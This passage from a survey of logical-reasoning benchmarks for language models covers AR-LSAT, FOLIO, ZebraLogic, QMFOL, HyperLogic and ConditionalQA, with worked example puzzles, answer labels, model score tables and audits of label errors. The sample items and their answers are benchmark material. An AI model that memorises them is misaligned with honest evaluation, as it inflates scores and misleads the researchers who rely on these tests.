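| Statement | Orders in which it holds | Must it be true? | Could it be true? | Label it would have in FOLIO |
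|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin plays before Fernando | 10 | Yes | Yes | True |
| Fernando plays fourth | 5 | No | Yes | Unknown |
| Hakim plays second | 0 | No | No | False |

About 27% of the questions ask what could be true or false, and 26% ask what must be. Many also add a temporary condition. One question about the recital supposes that Juanita plays earlier than Ginny and asks what could be true. Only the second arrangement in the list satisfies this condition, so Kevin, Juanita and Ginny play in that order, followed by the pair. The correct option is that Fernando plays fourth. The other four options are impossible because they put Ginny second, Hakim third, Juanita third or Kevin second.

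The rules don't determine the order of the recital, but the problem is still complete, because the questions are about which orders are permitted, and the rules determine that exactly. "Could Fernando play fourth?" has a definite answer even though "Does Fernando play fourth?" does not. A solver who asked for the actual order would have misunderstood the task.

The puzzle doesn't contain a contradiction either, since inconsistent rules would allow no orders. Wrong answer options often conflict with the rules, but they aren't premises. The "maybe" answers in bAbI's task 10 also depend on a set of possible situations. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) contrasts AR-LSAT with generated zebra puzzles, in which the solver must fill in a complete grid.

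In 3.5% of the questions, information is missing, and the solver has to choose a new condition that would leave only one solution. For the recital, "Juanita plays second and Hakim plays last" would be such a condition. This resembles ProofWriter's abduction task, except that the solver picks from five options. Some puzzles also require a little common knowledge, such as that 9:00 a.m. is in the morning. These exceptions are small, so the "no" for incomplete information is still fair.

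The original scores on AR-LSAT were low. Random guessing gives 20%, and RoBERTa reached 23.1% after training on 1,585 questions. Zhong and colleagues also built a system that scored 30.9%. It turned the rules into about 20 kinds of logical function, such as "before" and "if–then", and searched for every arrangement that satisfied them. It most often failed because its functions couldn't express a rule, such as one requiring each crew member to do at least one task. Ten undergraduates without LSAT training averaged 59.7% on a sample of nearly 100 questions.

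### Leaving the reasoning to a solver

Later systems replaced this fixed list of functions with a language model that translates the problem into formal logic for a solver. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) used the theorem prover Prover9 for FOLIO and the constraint solver Z3 for AR-LSAT. If the solver couldn't run a translation, the system used the language model's chain-of-thought answer. An optional step sent the solver's error message back to the model so it could correct the translation.

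Olausson and colleagues built a similar system, also called LINC, which produces ten translations of each problem and takes the most common answer.

Complete premises suit these systems because a solver can use only what the formulas state. If a needed fact is missing, Prover9 does not add it and the answer becomes "unknown", as happened with Harry and *Walden*. A literal translation of Leap-of-Thought's implicit problems would fail in the same way unless the language model added the missing fact. FOLIO's extra premises remove most of this difficulty, and AR-LSAT's rules were complete from the start.

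Translation is still difficult when people write the sentences. In the wild turkey story, GPT-4 translated "Eastern wild turkey" as WildTurkey(eastern), which makes "eastern" the name of a turkey instead of a type that Tom could belong to. The formula is well-formed, but it doesn't connect with the premises about Tom.

Pan and colleagues found that the solver could run 79.9% of GPT-4's translations for FOLIO but only 32.6% for AR-LSAT. Of the AR-LSAT translations that ran, 60% led to the right answer. About 20 percentage points of the system's 43% score therefore came from the solver, and the other 23 from GPT-4's own reasoning.

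Olausson and colleagues found that LINC and chain-of-thought reasoning made different mistakes. With GPT-4, LINC answered "uncertain" on 57% of the FOLIO problems, compared with 41% for chain of thought, because its translations often lost information. When LINC did answer "true" or "false", it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for chain of thought. Both methods failed on 21 problems, 16 of which were ambiguous or faulty.

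*Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) greatly improved the results on AR-LSAT. The system asks the language model for several plans for representing a puzzle, translates the puzzle according to each plan and runs the results. It keeps only the translations under which exactly one of the five options is correct, and takes a vote among them. This check works because each exam question has exactly one correct option. It would be less useful for FOLIO, where "unknown" is a legitimate answer, so a translation that has lost a premise can look normal.

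The table compares these systems with chain-of-thought reasoning by the same language model. CLOVER, another translation system, first breaks complicated sentences into parts. The Gemini result is from *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (Ni, Xiao and Liang, 2026). All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Dataset | System | Language model | Chain of thought | With a solver |
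|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | Logic-LM | GPT-4 | 70.6 | 78.9 |
| FOLIO, without 22 faulty problems | LINC | GPT-4 | 75.3 | 72.5 |
| FOLIO, partly repaired | Ni, Xiao and Liang's system | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.9 | 86.7 |
| AR-LSAT | Logic-LM | GPT-4 | 35.1 | 43.0 |
| AR-LSAT | CLOVER | GPT-4o | 36.1 | 62.8 |
| AR-LSAT | Draft-and-Prune | GPT-4o | 36.1 | 82.8 |

The AR-LSAT systems in the table all fall back on chain of thought when translation fails. Without this fallback, Draft-and-Prune still scored 78.0%, while CLOVER fell to 46.8%. Both used GPT-4o, so much of AR-LSAT's difficulty for that model must have been in finding a faithful translation. In LINC's test on FOLIO, the solver did not help GPT-4, which scored slightly higher with chain of thought, though the difference was not statistically significant.

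For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the improvement on FOLIO came mainly from conclusions labelled "false". It got 44.3% of these right when reasoning in text and 77.0% with the solver, while its accuracy on "true" conclusions hardly changed.

### Wrong formulas and wrong labels

Several teams have checked FOLIO's validation split and reached quite different results. Olausson and colleagues removed 22 of its 204 problems. Four had unbalanced parentheses in a formula, ten had unequal numbers of premises and formulas, and eight had a label that did not match what the formulas entailed.

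Ni, Xiao and Liang used the theorem prover Vampire to check a later release with 203 problems. Vampire confirmed the label from the original formulas in 154 cases and after automatic repairs in another ten. A person had to review the remaining 39 (19.2%). Ni, Xiao and Liang put potential label errors at 1.5%, but their method probably misses some. It repairs the formulas until they produce the expected label, so a wrong label can survive if a faulty repair supports it.

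The most thorough check is by Brunello and colleagues, who had two people with training in logic read the sentences and formulas. They found that 17 of the labels, or about 8.4%, were wrong. They also judged 42.5% of the formulas they examined to be incorrect and 17.8% of the sentences to be ambiguous.

Many formulas were wrong even though an inference engine had checked them, because the engine can only test whether the formulas lead to the stored label, not whether they mean the same as the sentences. A mistranslated premise often doesn't change the answer, especially if the proof doesn't use it.

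The sample template in the FOLIO paper's appendix also appears to have a wrong label. Its premises are that everything is either S or A, all S are M, all M are P, all A are B, all D are B, no C are B, and *a* is either C or P. One conclusion, labeled true, is that *a* cannot be either A or B if it is either C or D. The premises allow *a* to be S, M, P, D and B but not A or C, which makes the conclusion false because *a* is both a D and a B. They also allow *a* to be neither C nor D, which makes the conclusion true, so the right label is "unknown".

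Faulty formulas matter most when researchers use FOLIO to test translation into logical formulas. Brunello and colleagues scored three models against the original formulas and then against corrected ones, and the models' accuracy rose by 11 to 23 percentage points. Gemma 4 31B, the best of the three, went from 50.9% to 74.2%. These gains don't apply when models answer true, false or unknown, because those answers are scored against the labels rather than the formulas.

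If 8.4% of the labels are wrong, a model that reasons perfectly will score only about 92% on the main task. *HyperLogic* (2026) tested three recent models on 200 FOLIO problems at their highest reasoning settings. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.0%, GLM-5.3 86.0% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 84.5%. The same models scored at least 98.5% on ZebraLogic, a set of generated constraint puzzles. Faulty and ambiguous problems could explain much of the difference, though probably not all of it. The 1.5-point gap between the best and worst model on FOLIO is too small to rank them.

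AR-LSAT has had less scrutiny. Exam writers and years of use by students should have removed most errors from the questions, but researchers can still introduce mistakes when turning them into a dataset. Draft-and-Prune reports annotation problems in the test questions and presents a corrected set of 229.

### Questions that models may have seen

A fixed set of published problems can end up in a language model's training data, and the model may then remember an answer instead of working it out. Jiang and Zhai (2026) argue in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a single score on such a set mixes memory, language understanding, shortcuts and reasoning. Newly generated problems reduce the role of memory, although a model may still be familiar with the generator.

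AR-LSAT's questions are more likely than those in most datasets to appear in a model's training data, because they come from exams given between 1991 and 2016. FOLIO's problems were written from scratch, but they have been online since 2022. Olausson and colleagues could confirm that neither FOLIO nor ProofWriter was in the training data of StarCoder+, because it is an open model with a searchable training set. Outside researchers can't run the same check on a model whose developer keeps its training data private.

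Another safeguard is to test models on exams released after their training data ends. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on an LSAT from April 2025, after every model's training cutoff. Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 77 questions correctly, and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 each missed one. GPT-5 scored 98.7% on this exam and 98.8% on 1,037 questions from ten other LSATs, so there is no sign that it depended on having seen the questions before.

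Ku's exam contained only reading comprehension questions and logical reasoning questions about short arguments. It had no puzzles like the one about the recital, so the perfect score is not a score on AR-LSAT. But it suggests that a model can score very high on questions written by the same organisation without having memorised the answers.

### What human writing gains and costs

FOLIO has a vocabulary of 4,351 words, compared with 101 for RuleTaker, and 76 different sentence structures in its formulas, compared with 48. Human writing also makes translating sentences into formulas a real part of the task. When a program uses a fixed template to turn formulas into sentences, a model only has to reverse the template. FOLIO's writers chose their own words, and there may be several reasonable ways to represent what they wrote as formulas.

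The "no" for automatic difficulty control is right for both datasets, because making harder problems takes human work. FOLIO's templates come closest, since a program could easily chain more syllogisms together, but a person would still have to fill in the new templates and check that the sentences made sense. For AR-LSAT, a person would have to invent a new puzzle and make sure that each question had exactly one correct option. Adding rules to an old puzzle might not make it harder, because extra rules can rule out arrangements that the solver would otherwise have to consider.

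Language models may be changing this. HyperLogic started with 228 Chinese problems written by undergraduates, which a group of AI agents rewrote to be harder. Two other agents, based on different models, then separately translated each problem into logic, and solvers worked out the answers. A human expert oversaw the checking, and HyperLogic includes only problems for which both corrected translations gave the same answers.

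Seven models scored between 83.9% and 89.8% on the original problems and between 44.6% and 77.6% on the first set of rewritten ones. Part of this drop is due to stricter scoring. The rewritten problems have an average of 4.7 questions each, and a model gets credit only if it answers all of them correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 92.6% of the individual rewritten questions correctly, slightly better than its score on the originals. The second set was harder, with far more possible situations to consider. No model exceeded 16% on it without tools, and the best reached 57% when it could write and run code. With this method, a person still has to confirm that the formulas match the text, the step that often went wrong in FOLIO.

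## ZebraLogic, QMFOL and other generators that vary more than depth

Generators such as RuleTaker, ProofWriter and PrOntoQA make problems harder mainly by lengthening the proof. Newer generators also vary the number of possible solutions, the number of "ands" and "ors", the wording or the amount of text. All of these changes can lower a model's score, but they make problems difficult in different ways.

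### Logic-grid puzzles with exactly one solution

Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, generated 1,000 logic-grid puzzles, also known as zebra puzzles. Each puzzle has N houses in a row and M attributes, such as name, drink and hobby. Every attribute has N values, one for each house, and the model has to fill in the whole grid. One puzzle has three houses, whose residents are Arnold, Eric and Peter. They drink milk, water and tea, and their hobbies are cooking, photography and gardening. The clues, slightly reworded, are:

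1. Arnold does not live in the first house.
2. Eric drinks milk.
3. The photographer does not live in the first house.
4. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
5. Arnold drinks water.
6. The milk drinker does not live in the second house.

The milk drinker has a neighbour on the left, so can't live in the first house, and clue 6 rules out the second. Eric therefore lives in the third house and the cook in the second. Arnold can't live in the first house, so he is the cook, and Peter lives in the first house and drinks tea. Eric must be the photographer, which leaves gardening for Peter.

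To make such a puzzle, the program fills in a grid at random and lists every clue that is true of it. It then removes clues one at a time, putting a clue back if a solver finds that the original grid is no longer the only solution. It stops when every remaining clue is necessary, which leaves 10.4 clues on average.

A puzzle with exactly one solution can't have missing or contradictory clues. Without clue 6, the milk drinker could also live in the second house, and the example would have three solutions. Adding the clue "Peter drinks water" would leave it with no solution. ZebraLogic therefore doesn't need an "unknown" label. It also has no distractors, because every clue is needed to complete the grid.

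A solver can use this guarantee. *EMMA* (2026) includes notes for AI agents that solve such puzzles by writing code. According to the notes, an agent whose code finds no solution should look for a bug in its own work and not drop any clues. This advice suits ZebraLogic but would be wrong for a benchmark with real contradictions.

### Possible arrangements and solver conflicts

Lin and colleagues measure a puzzle's difficulty partly by its search space, the number of ways to fill in the grid before reading the clues. With N houses, the values of one attribute can go in N! orders, so M attributes give (N!)^M arrangements. The example has (3!)³ = 6³ = 216. Adding a fourth attribute would raise this to 6⁴ = 1,296, and adding a fourth house instead would raise it to 24³ = 13,824, although either change produces a grid with 12 cells. The largest puzzles, with six houses and six attributes, have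 about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ arrangements.

This number doesn't depend on the clues. A puzzle with six houses and six attributes has 1.4 × 10¹⁷ arrangements even if its clues state where every value belongs, so that a model could copy out the answer.

The second measure does depend on the clues. Lin and colleagues count the conflicts that the constraint solver Z3 runs into, averaged over 32 runs. Z3 tries out a value, works out the consequences and backs up if they contradict a clue, which counts as a conflict. A puzzle with no conflicts usually needs only straightforward deduction. As in a proof by contradiction, the clues conflict with a temporary assumption, not with each other.

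Puzzles with search spaces of the same size can produce very different numbers of Z3 conflicts. In one example, *SMTrap* (2026) replaces seven of a puzzle's 60 clues without changing its solution. The old clues give positions, such as which house the cat owner lives in, while the new ones mostly say who lives next to whom. The number of possible arrangements stays the same, but conflicts rise from 290 to 5,720. *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems* (2026) uses a harder variant of ZebraLogic with search spaces of similar size but many more conflicts. Conflicts are probably the better measure of the reasoning required, although they depend on how Z3 searches, and a language model may search differently.

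Accuracy on ZebraLogic fell as either measure rose. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved, grouped by the number of arrangements.

| Model | Under 10³ | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | Over 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
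| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Most models had trouble with puzzles that had more than ten million arrangements or more than 20 conflicts. Larger models did better on small puzzles, but model size helped much less on large ones.

The scoring exaggerates the decline, because a single wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. If a model got each cell right 98% of the time and its errors were independent, it would solve 92% of four-cell puzzles but only 48% of 36-cell puzzles.

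Lin and colleagues suggested that the results reflected inherent limits of the language models of the time. But the three recent models that *HyperLogic* tested on the original puzzles solved nearly all the ones they attempted. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) adds 400 larger puzzles, including some with seven houses and five attributes, which have about 3 × 10¹⁸ possible arrangements.

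### Depth, width and distractors in QMFOL

ZebraLogic's generator varies the size of the grid, which also changes the number of arrangements, the length of the text and usually the number of conflicts. In *QMFOL*, Zheng and colleagues tried to separate the sources of difficulty by giving their generator independent settings for depth, width, the number of distractors, the correct label and the topic.

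The program starts with a chain of rules, one for each level of depth. A chain of depth two might be "Every student who has passed the exam is eligible to graduate" and "Every student who is eligible to graduate gets a diploma." To add width, the program picks a rule at random and adds a condition or an alternative conclusion. The first rule might become "Every student who has passed the exam and finished the course is eligible to graduate", and the second might end with "gets a diploma or a certificate". The width is now two. In PrOntoQA-OOD, by contrast, width is the number of premises a step combines.

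The program can create questions with any of three labels from these rules:

| Facts about Mia | Conclusion | Label |
|---|---|---|
| She passed the exam and does not get a certificate. | If she finished the course, she gets a diploma. | True |
| She passed the exam and does not get a certificate. | She finished the course and does not get a diploma. | False |
| She passed the exam and finished the course. | She gets a diploma. | Unknown |

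In the last row, Mia might get a certificate instead. Other "unknown" questions require the model to avoid reasoning backwards. For example, getting a diploma doesn't prove that Mia passed the exam. The facts are always compatible with the rules, so QMFOL has undetermined questions but no contradictory premises.

The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 chooses meanings for the symbols and writes the English sentences. It then translates them back into logic, and the theorem prover Vampire works out the label. If the label is wrong, the program tries again, up to a limit. This check could miss two translation errors that cancel out. Zheng and colleagues read 50 problems and found no inconsistencies, but a sample of that size could easily miss an error rate of a few percent.

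The published test has 2,880 problems, with depths and widths from 5 to 20 and up to 20 distractors. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, overall and for each label.

| Model | All | True | False | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 97.4 | 99.4 | 93.9 | 99.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.2 | 98.1 | 86.4 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 90.9 | 99.1 | 90.3 | 83.2 |
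| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.0 | 98.0 | 67.5 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60.3 | 77.1 | 11.9 | 92.0 |

Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 answered "unknown" to 87.7% of the false statements, so its 92% score on "unknown" questions mostly reflects overuse of that answer. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models tend to reason forwards from the premises. This can lead directly to a true conclusion, but to reject a false one, a model has to prove the opposite.

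Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 with high effort were about as accurate at depth and width 20 as at 5, while Qwen3.5-27B lost 9 points and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 13.

The topic also affected accuracy, even with the same logic. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning scored 96.7% on problems about universities but 77.9% on problems about mathematics, where it tended to use outside knowledge. One problem states that every natural number is a multiple of 2 and asks whether it follows that no natural number is a Mersenne number. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered "true" because Mersenne numbers have the form 2ⁿ − 1 and are odd. The right answer is "unknown" because the premises don't define Mersenne numbers.

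### Is there a sudden collapse?

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Phase Transitions*, combine several sources of difficulty into one score. They translate a problem into logical formulas and add up points for the symbols: 1 for each "and" or inclusive "or", 2 for each "not", "all" or "some", 3 for each "if–then" or "if and only if", and 3.5 for each exclusive "or". They then add 2 points for each hop in the proof and take the square root of the total.

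The original museum theory has two rules, each with an "all" and an "if–then", which gives 10 points. The two hops add 4, so the score is √14, or about 3.7. Adding the rule "Every dentist gets into the museum free" would raise the score to √19, or about 4.4, without changing the proof. The measure therefore combines the difficulty of the proof with the amount of logic the model has to read.

Zhang and colleagues argue that accuracy stays fairly stable as this score rises, then drops abruptly at a critical point. Their problems have three possible answers, including "uncertain", so guessing gives about 33%. The table shows accuracy in percent for four of their models, from the simplest group of problems (1) to the most complex (9).

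| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 100.0 | 94.6 | 82.3 | 84.1 | 79.0 | 70.1 | 45.5 | 32.0 | 34.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93.3 | 92.3 | 90.2 | 83.6 | 69.7 | 49.5 | 50.8 | 41.9 | 40.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.0 | 91.2 | 87.4 | 82.6 | 70.1 | 70.4 | 59.1 | 53.5 | 43.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.3 | 86.3 | 87.3 | 77.9 | 71.8 | 59.6 | 48.1 | 47.3 | 46.9 |

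Qwen3-14B fits the claim of a collapse best, with a drop of almost 25 points between groups 6 and 7, but it had already lost 30 points by group 6. GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek V3.1 never lose more than 13 points between neighbouring groups, and they finish well above chance. "Steady decline, steeper in the middle" would describe most of these results better than "collapse".

QMFOL provides further evidence against a universal collapse. A problem with depth and width 20 gets 100 points for its 20 rules, 20 for the extra "ands" and "ors" and 40 for the hops. Its score is therefore at least √160, or 12.6, before counting distractors. Among the problems with 14 to 17 premises in *Logical Phase Transitions*, accuracy had fallen to 49.6% at scores of 8.5 to 9.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 with high effort still did well at a score of 12.6, probably because they reasoned at length. The longest responses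 in Zhang and colleagues' analysis of response length had only about 400 tokens.

The combined score also predicts accuracy only slightly better than the number of hops. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.39 before taking the square root, compared with −0.37 for hops alone, even though Zhang and colleagues chose the weights to make the correlation strong. But the score does capture more than the number of premises. Among problems with 14 to 17 premises, accuracy fell from 77.8% to 49.6% as the score rose.

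### The same problem in two wordings

Jiang and Zhai argue that a model has a reasoning skill only if it can apply the skill to problems of any size and in any equivalent wording. They test this with problems that describe the order of n people in a line, using n − 1 statements about neighbours, such as "Amy is in front of Bob". The question is whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other.

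The model gets each problem in two versions. The second shuffles the sentences and reverses some of them, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy". The model succeeds only if it answers both versions correctly. The table shows success rates for lines of 4 to 1,024 people. None of these models reasoned at length.

| Model | Original version right | Reworded version right | Both right |
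|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1 | 89.8 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5 | 94.1 | 87.1 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.4 | 72.9 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.0 | 72.0 | 54.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.6 | 53.3 | 33.2 |

GPT-5-mini got exactly one of the two wordings right in 32.9% of the pairs. Its scores in the first two columns are still close because the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out. Separate scores aren't enough to work out how often a model gets both versions right. With scores of 70% and 72%, it could be anywhere from 42% to 70% of the pairs.

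Replacing "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right" even changed the ranking, so a test with a single wording could have ranked either GPT-4.1 or Qwen3.5-27B first. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original version fell to 70.9%, while Qwen3.5-27B's rose to 86.2%. GPT-4.1 answered "yes" to 78% of these questions, although "yes" was correct for only half.

Longer reasoning removed most of these errors. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 99.9% of the original problems and 99.4% of the reworded ones, with up to 1,024 people per problem. By Jiang and Zhai's strict standard, even a few errors count against the claim that a model has the skill, and no finite test can prove that it does. The share of pairs in which a model gets both versions right is more useful for comparing models than this pass-or-fail verdict.

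The number of people doesn't measure reasoning depth here. The person at the front appears in only one statement, which puts them ahead of somebody else, so a model can answer the question without following the chain. The number of possible orders doesn't measure difficulty either. A line of 20 people has 20! possible orders, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, which is more than the number of possible solutions to the largest original ZebraLogic puzzle, but one statement is still enough to answer the question. The statements always fix a single order, so the test has no missing facts, contradictions or "unknown" label.

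### Reading length and output limits

Distractors make a problem longer, and length alone can make it harder. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on QMFOL fell from 76.7% without distractors to 50.4% with 20. To test whether length caused the drop, Zheng and colleagues added 600 tokens of filler, about the length of the distractors, to the problems without distractors. With the filler, accuracy was 75.7%, so almost all of the drop came from the content of the distractors.

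Length can still matter. In tests by Al-Negheimish and colleagues, longer Prolog programs lowered accuracy even on questions that needed no reasoning steps. Qwen3-32B could ignore the filler, which was labelled as unimportant, but a model has to search a program's rules to find the relevant ones.

Models can also run out of tokens before they answer. Jiang and Zhai gave Qwen3.5-27B up to 24,000 tokens per problem. It was right on 100% of the original versions it finished, but on only 87% of all the original versions. In HyperLogic's easier set of rewritten problems, GLM-5.3 reached its limit of 131,000 tokens without a usable answer in 99 of 585 attempts. A benchmark that counts unfinished attempts as wrong partly measures how concisely a model reasons.

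Lin and colleagues found a related pattern in o1-preview, an early version of o1. It used about 400 hidden reasoning tokens per conflict on puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, but its total token use stopped growing above 30 conflicts. It may have stopped reasoning too early on the hardest puzzles or been unable to find a next step.

### Problems that call for code

HyperLogic's hardest set contains 100 problems that are too large for a model to work through without tools. They average about 8,700 Chinese characters, so they also require a lot of reading. The AI agents that wrote them added rules that prevent a solver from splitting a problem into smaller ones. Suppose a solver must determine which of ten people are eligible for something. It can check the ten records separately if each person's eligibility depends only on their own record, but it may have to consider all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations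 if each person's eligibility also depends on whether the others are eligible.

Seven models attempted these problems without tools, with a computer where they could write and run code, and with a computer that also had a software library for describing logic problems. The table shows average accuracy in percent over three runs.

| Model | No tools | Code | Code and logic library |
|---|---|---|---|
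| Claude Opus 5 | 15.6 | 55.7 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.7 | 40.3 | 45.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 12.0 | 39.3 | 38.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.3 | 26.0 | 20.0 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 5.0 | 26.0 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.0 | 41.3 | 43.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.0 | 20.7 | 31.3 |

Code helped every model and changed what made the problems difficult. A model that can run Z3 on a ZebraLogic puzzle doesn't have to search for the solution itself, so the number of arrangements and the number of conflicts matter little. The main difficulty becomes translating the clues correctly. According to EMMA's notes, if "biking" is both a hobby and another kind of activity, code that uses the same name for both can make a solvable puzzle look impossible.

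Even a simple program that checks answers would help GPT-4o solve more ZebraLogic puzzles. Lin and colleagues had the model attempt each puzzle 128 times. At least one attempt was right for 69.1% of the puzzles, but choosing the most common values across attempts raised its score only from 31.7% to 37.6%. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, so a program could find a correct attempt by checking which grids satisfy all the clues.

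Translation is much harder in HyperLogic, where the two translating agents sometimes made the same mistake. Both translations needed correction for 27% of the questions on which the agents' answers agreed. The logic library didn't reliably help. Most models tended to write ordinary Python code that tried out combinations instead of using it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6 did worse when the library was available.

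HyperLogic has no "unknown" label for facts that the text leaves open. As in AR-LSAT, the questions are about the situations that the rules allow, for example whether something is possible or certain, or how many cases there are.

Some of the hardest problems contain contradictory rules, and the model has to find a minimal conflicting set, meaning statements that can't all be true but become consistent if any one is removed. In the museum theory with the red-coat rule, all five statements belong to the conflict, while an extra rule about dentists would not. These questions had the lowest accuracy of any type in HyperLogic's hardest set. The models could write and run code, but averaged only 15.3% on them, with or without the logic library.

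## ConditionalQA, Leap-of-Thought, ENWN and QuestBench: a needed fact is left out

ZebraLogic and QMFOL give the model every premise it needs to find the right answer. Four other benchmarks deliberately leave one out, and each expects a different response. The theory about Pavel, the cellist who may get into the museum free, shows how they differ:

| Benchmark | What the problem leaves out | What the model must do | Response in the museum example |
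|---|---|---|---|
| ConditionalQA (2021) | Facts about the person asking | Give each possible answer with its conditions | "Yes, if Pavel is a cellist" |
| Leap-of-Thought (2020) | A piece of general knowledge | Answer as if the fact were there | "Yes" |
| ENWN (2022) | One premise of a proof | Write the premise | "Every cellist is a musician" |
| QuestBench (2025) | A fact about this particular problem | Choose the question that would settle it | "Is Pavel a cellist?" |

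A model can give a wrong answer to a problem with a missing fact for several reasons. It may lack the fact, or have learned it but reason incorrectly. It may also fail to detect the gap, or detect it and answer anyway. The four benchmarks differ in how well they separate these causes.

### ConditionalQA: answers that depend on conditions

*ConditionalQA* (Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2021) uses 652 public policy pages from the UK government's website, on subjects such as visas and driving penalties. Each problem consists of one page, a short scenario about a person and a question.

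The people who wrote the questions saw only a page's table of contents and its opening subsection. They didn't know which details would matter, so their scenarios omit some relevant facts and include some irrelevant ones, as real enquiries do. Other workers then read the whole page, wrote the answers and selected the conditions. A condition is something that the scenario doesn't mention but that must be true for an answer to be right. For each condition, the model only has to select the paragraph or list item that contains it.

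In the paper's main example, Ann lives in the UK, her husband has died of cancer, and she needs help to give him a decent funeral. She wants to know if she is eligible for a Funeral Expenses Payment. The page contains these rules, slightly reworded:

1. The applicant must be the partner, a close relative or a close friend of the person who died.
2. The applicant must be arranging a funeral in the UK.
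3. The applicant might not get the payment if another close relative of the person who died is in work.

Ann meets the first requirement because she was married to him. The scenario leaves out where the funeral will be and whether any other close relative, such as her husband's brother, has a job. The stored answer therefore has two parts: "yes" if the funeral is in the UK, and "no" if another close relative is in work. A model that answered "unknown" would get no credit, although neither "yes" nor "no" follows from the scenario.

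### Can "yes" and "no" both apply?

Kazemi and colleagues gave ConditionalQA only a partial mark for contradictory information because they took the conditions for "yes" and "no" to exclude each other. Ann's case is a counterexample, because both of her conditions could be true:

| Is the funeral in the UK? | Is another close relative in work? | Stored answers that apply | What the page's rules imply |
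|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | "Yes" | She can get the payment |
| Yes | Yes | "Yes" and "no" | She might not get it |
| No | Yes | "No" | She can't get it |
| No | No | Neither | She can't get it |

The second row contains a real conflict between the stored answers. A careful reader can resolve it, because the rule about relatives is an exception to the general rule. The general rule works like a defeasible rule, except that the page doesn't state which rule has priority. The annotators could have avoided the conflict by adding "no other close relative is in work" to the conditions for "yes".

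Other questions do have conditions that exclude each other. In one, the on-the-spot fine for not cleaning up after a dog is a fixed sum, but the fine can be up to ten times as much if the case goes to court.

The partial mark is still reasonable, but for a different reason. Some rules conflict, and the model has to report both outcomes without deciding between them. Only 122 of the 1,751 yes/no questions have both answers.

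### Scoring an answer together with its conditions

ConditionalQA's joint score multiplies two numbers. The first measures whether the answer is right. The second is the F1 score of the conditions, which combines precision (the share of the named conditions that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct conditions that the model named):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

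Suppose a model answers "yes" to Ann and gives two conditions. The first, that the funeral is in the UK, is correct. The second, that she was close to the person who died, is unnecessary because the scenario has already settled it. Precision is 0.5 and recall is 1, so F1 is about 0.67. The answer matches exactly, so it scores 1 × 0.67 = 0.67. The model missed the stored answer "no", which scores 0, so the problem's total is the average of the two scores, about 0.33. A model that gives too many answers also loses marks. *Chain of Condition* calls this measure "Conditional EM" when the answer must match exactly, and "Conditional F1" when a partial match counts.

 
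*Chain of Condition* (2024), a later paper on the same dataset, reports both alongside the scores for answers alone.

If an answer has no conditions, the model must return an empty list, and a single unneeded condition reduces the score to zero. This makes naming any condition risky, because 2,475 of the 3,278 answerable questions have none. A program that got every answer right but never named a condition would get full marks on those questions and on the 149 unanswerable ones, so it would score at least 76.6% on the whole dataset. People scored 73.3% on a sample of 80 questions. The joint score over all questions is therefore a poor measure of whether a model can identify missing facts. The score on questions with conditional answers is much more useful.

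### Moving a condition into the scenario

Sun and colleagues made another 325 questions by changing the scenarios of existing ones. A worker picked one of the stored conditions and rewrote the scenario to include it. Other workers then answered the new version.

For example, a new version of Ann's scenario might add that the funeral will be in Leeds. The answer "yes" would then no longer depend on where the funeral is, but "no" would still depend on whether a relative is in work. The page and the question stay the same, so a model that ignores the scenario will give the same response to both versions and can't be completely right on both.

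Pairs like this can also help explain a failure. A model that handles only the version with the added fact can apply the rule but doesn't notice when the fact is missing. Sun and colleagues don't report separate scores for the pairs, so their results can't show how often this happens.

### Scores on ConditionalQA

The original tests used three question-answering systems, ETC, DocHopper and FiD. The table shows the percentage of exact matches for answers alone and for answers with their conditions.

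| System | Yes/no questions, answers | Yes/no questions, with conditions | Questions with conditional answers, answers | Questions with conditional answers, with conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes", no conditions | 62.2 | 42.8 | – | – |
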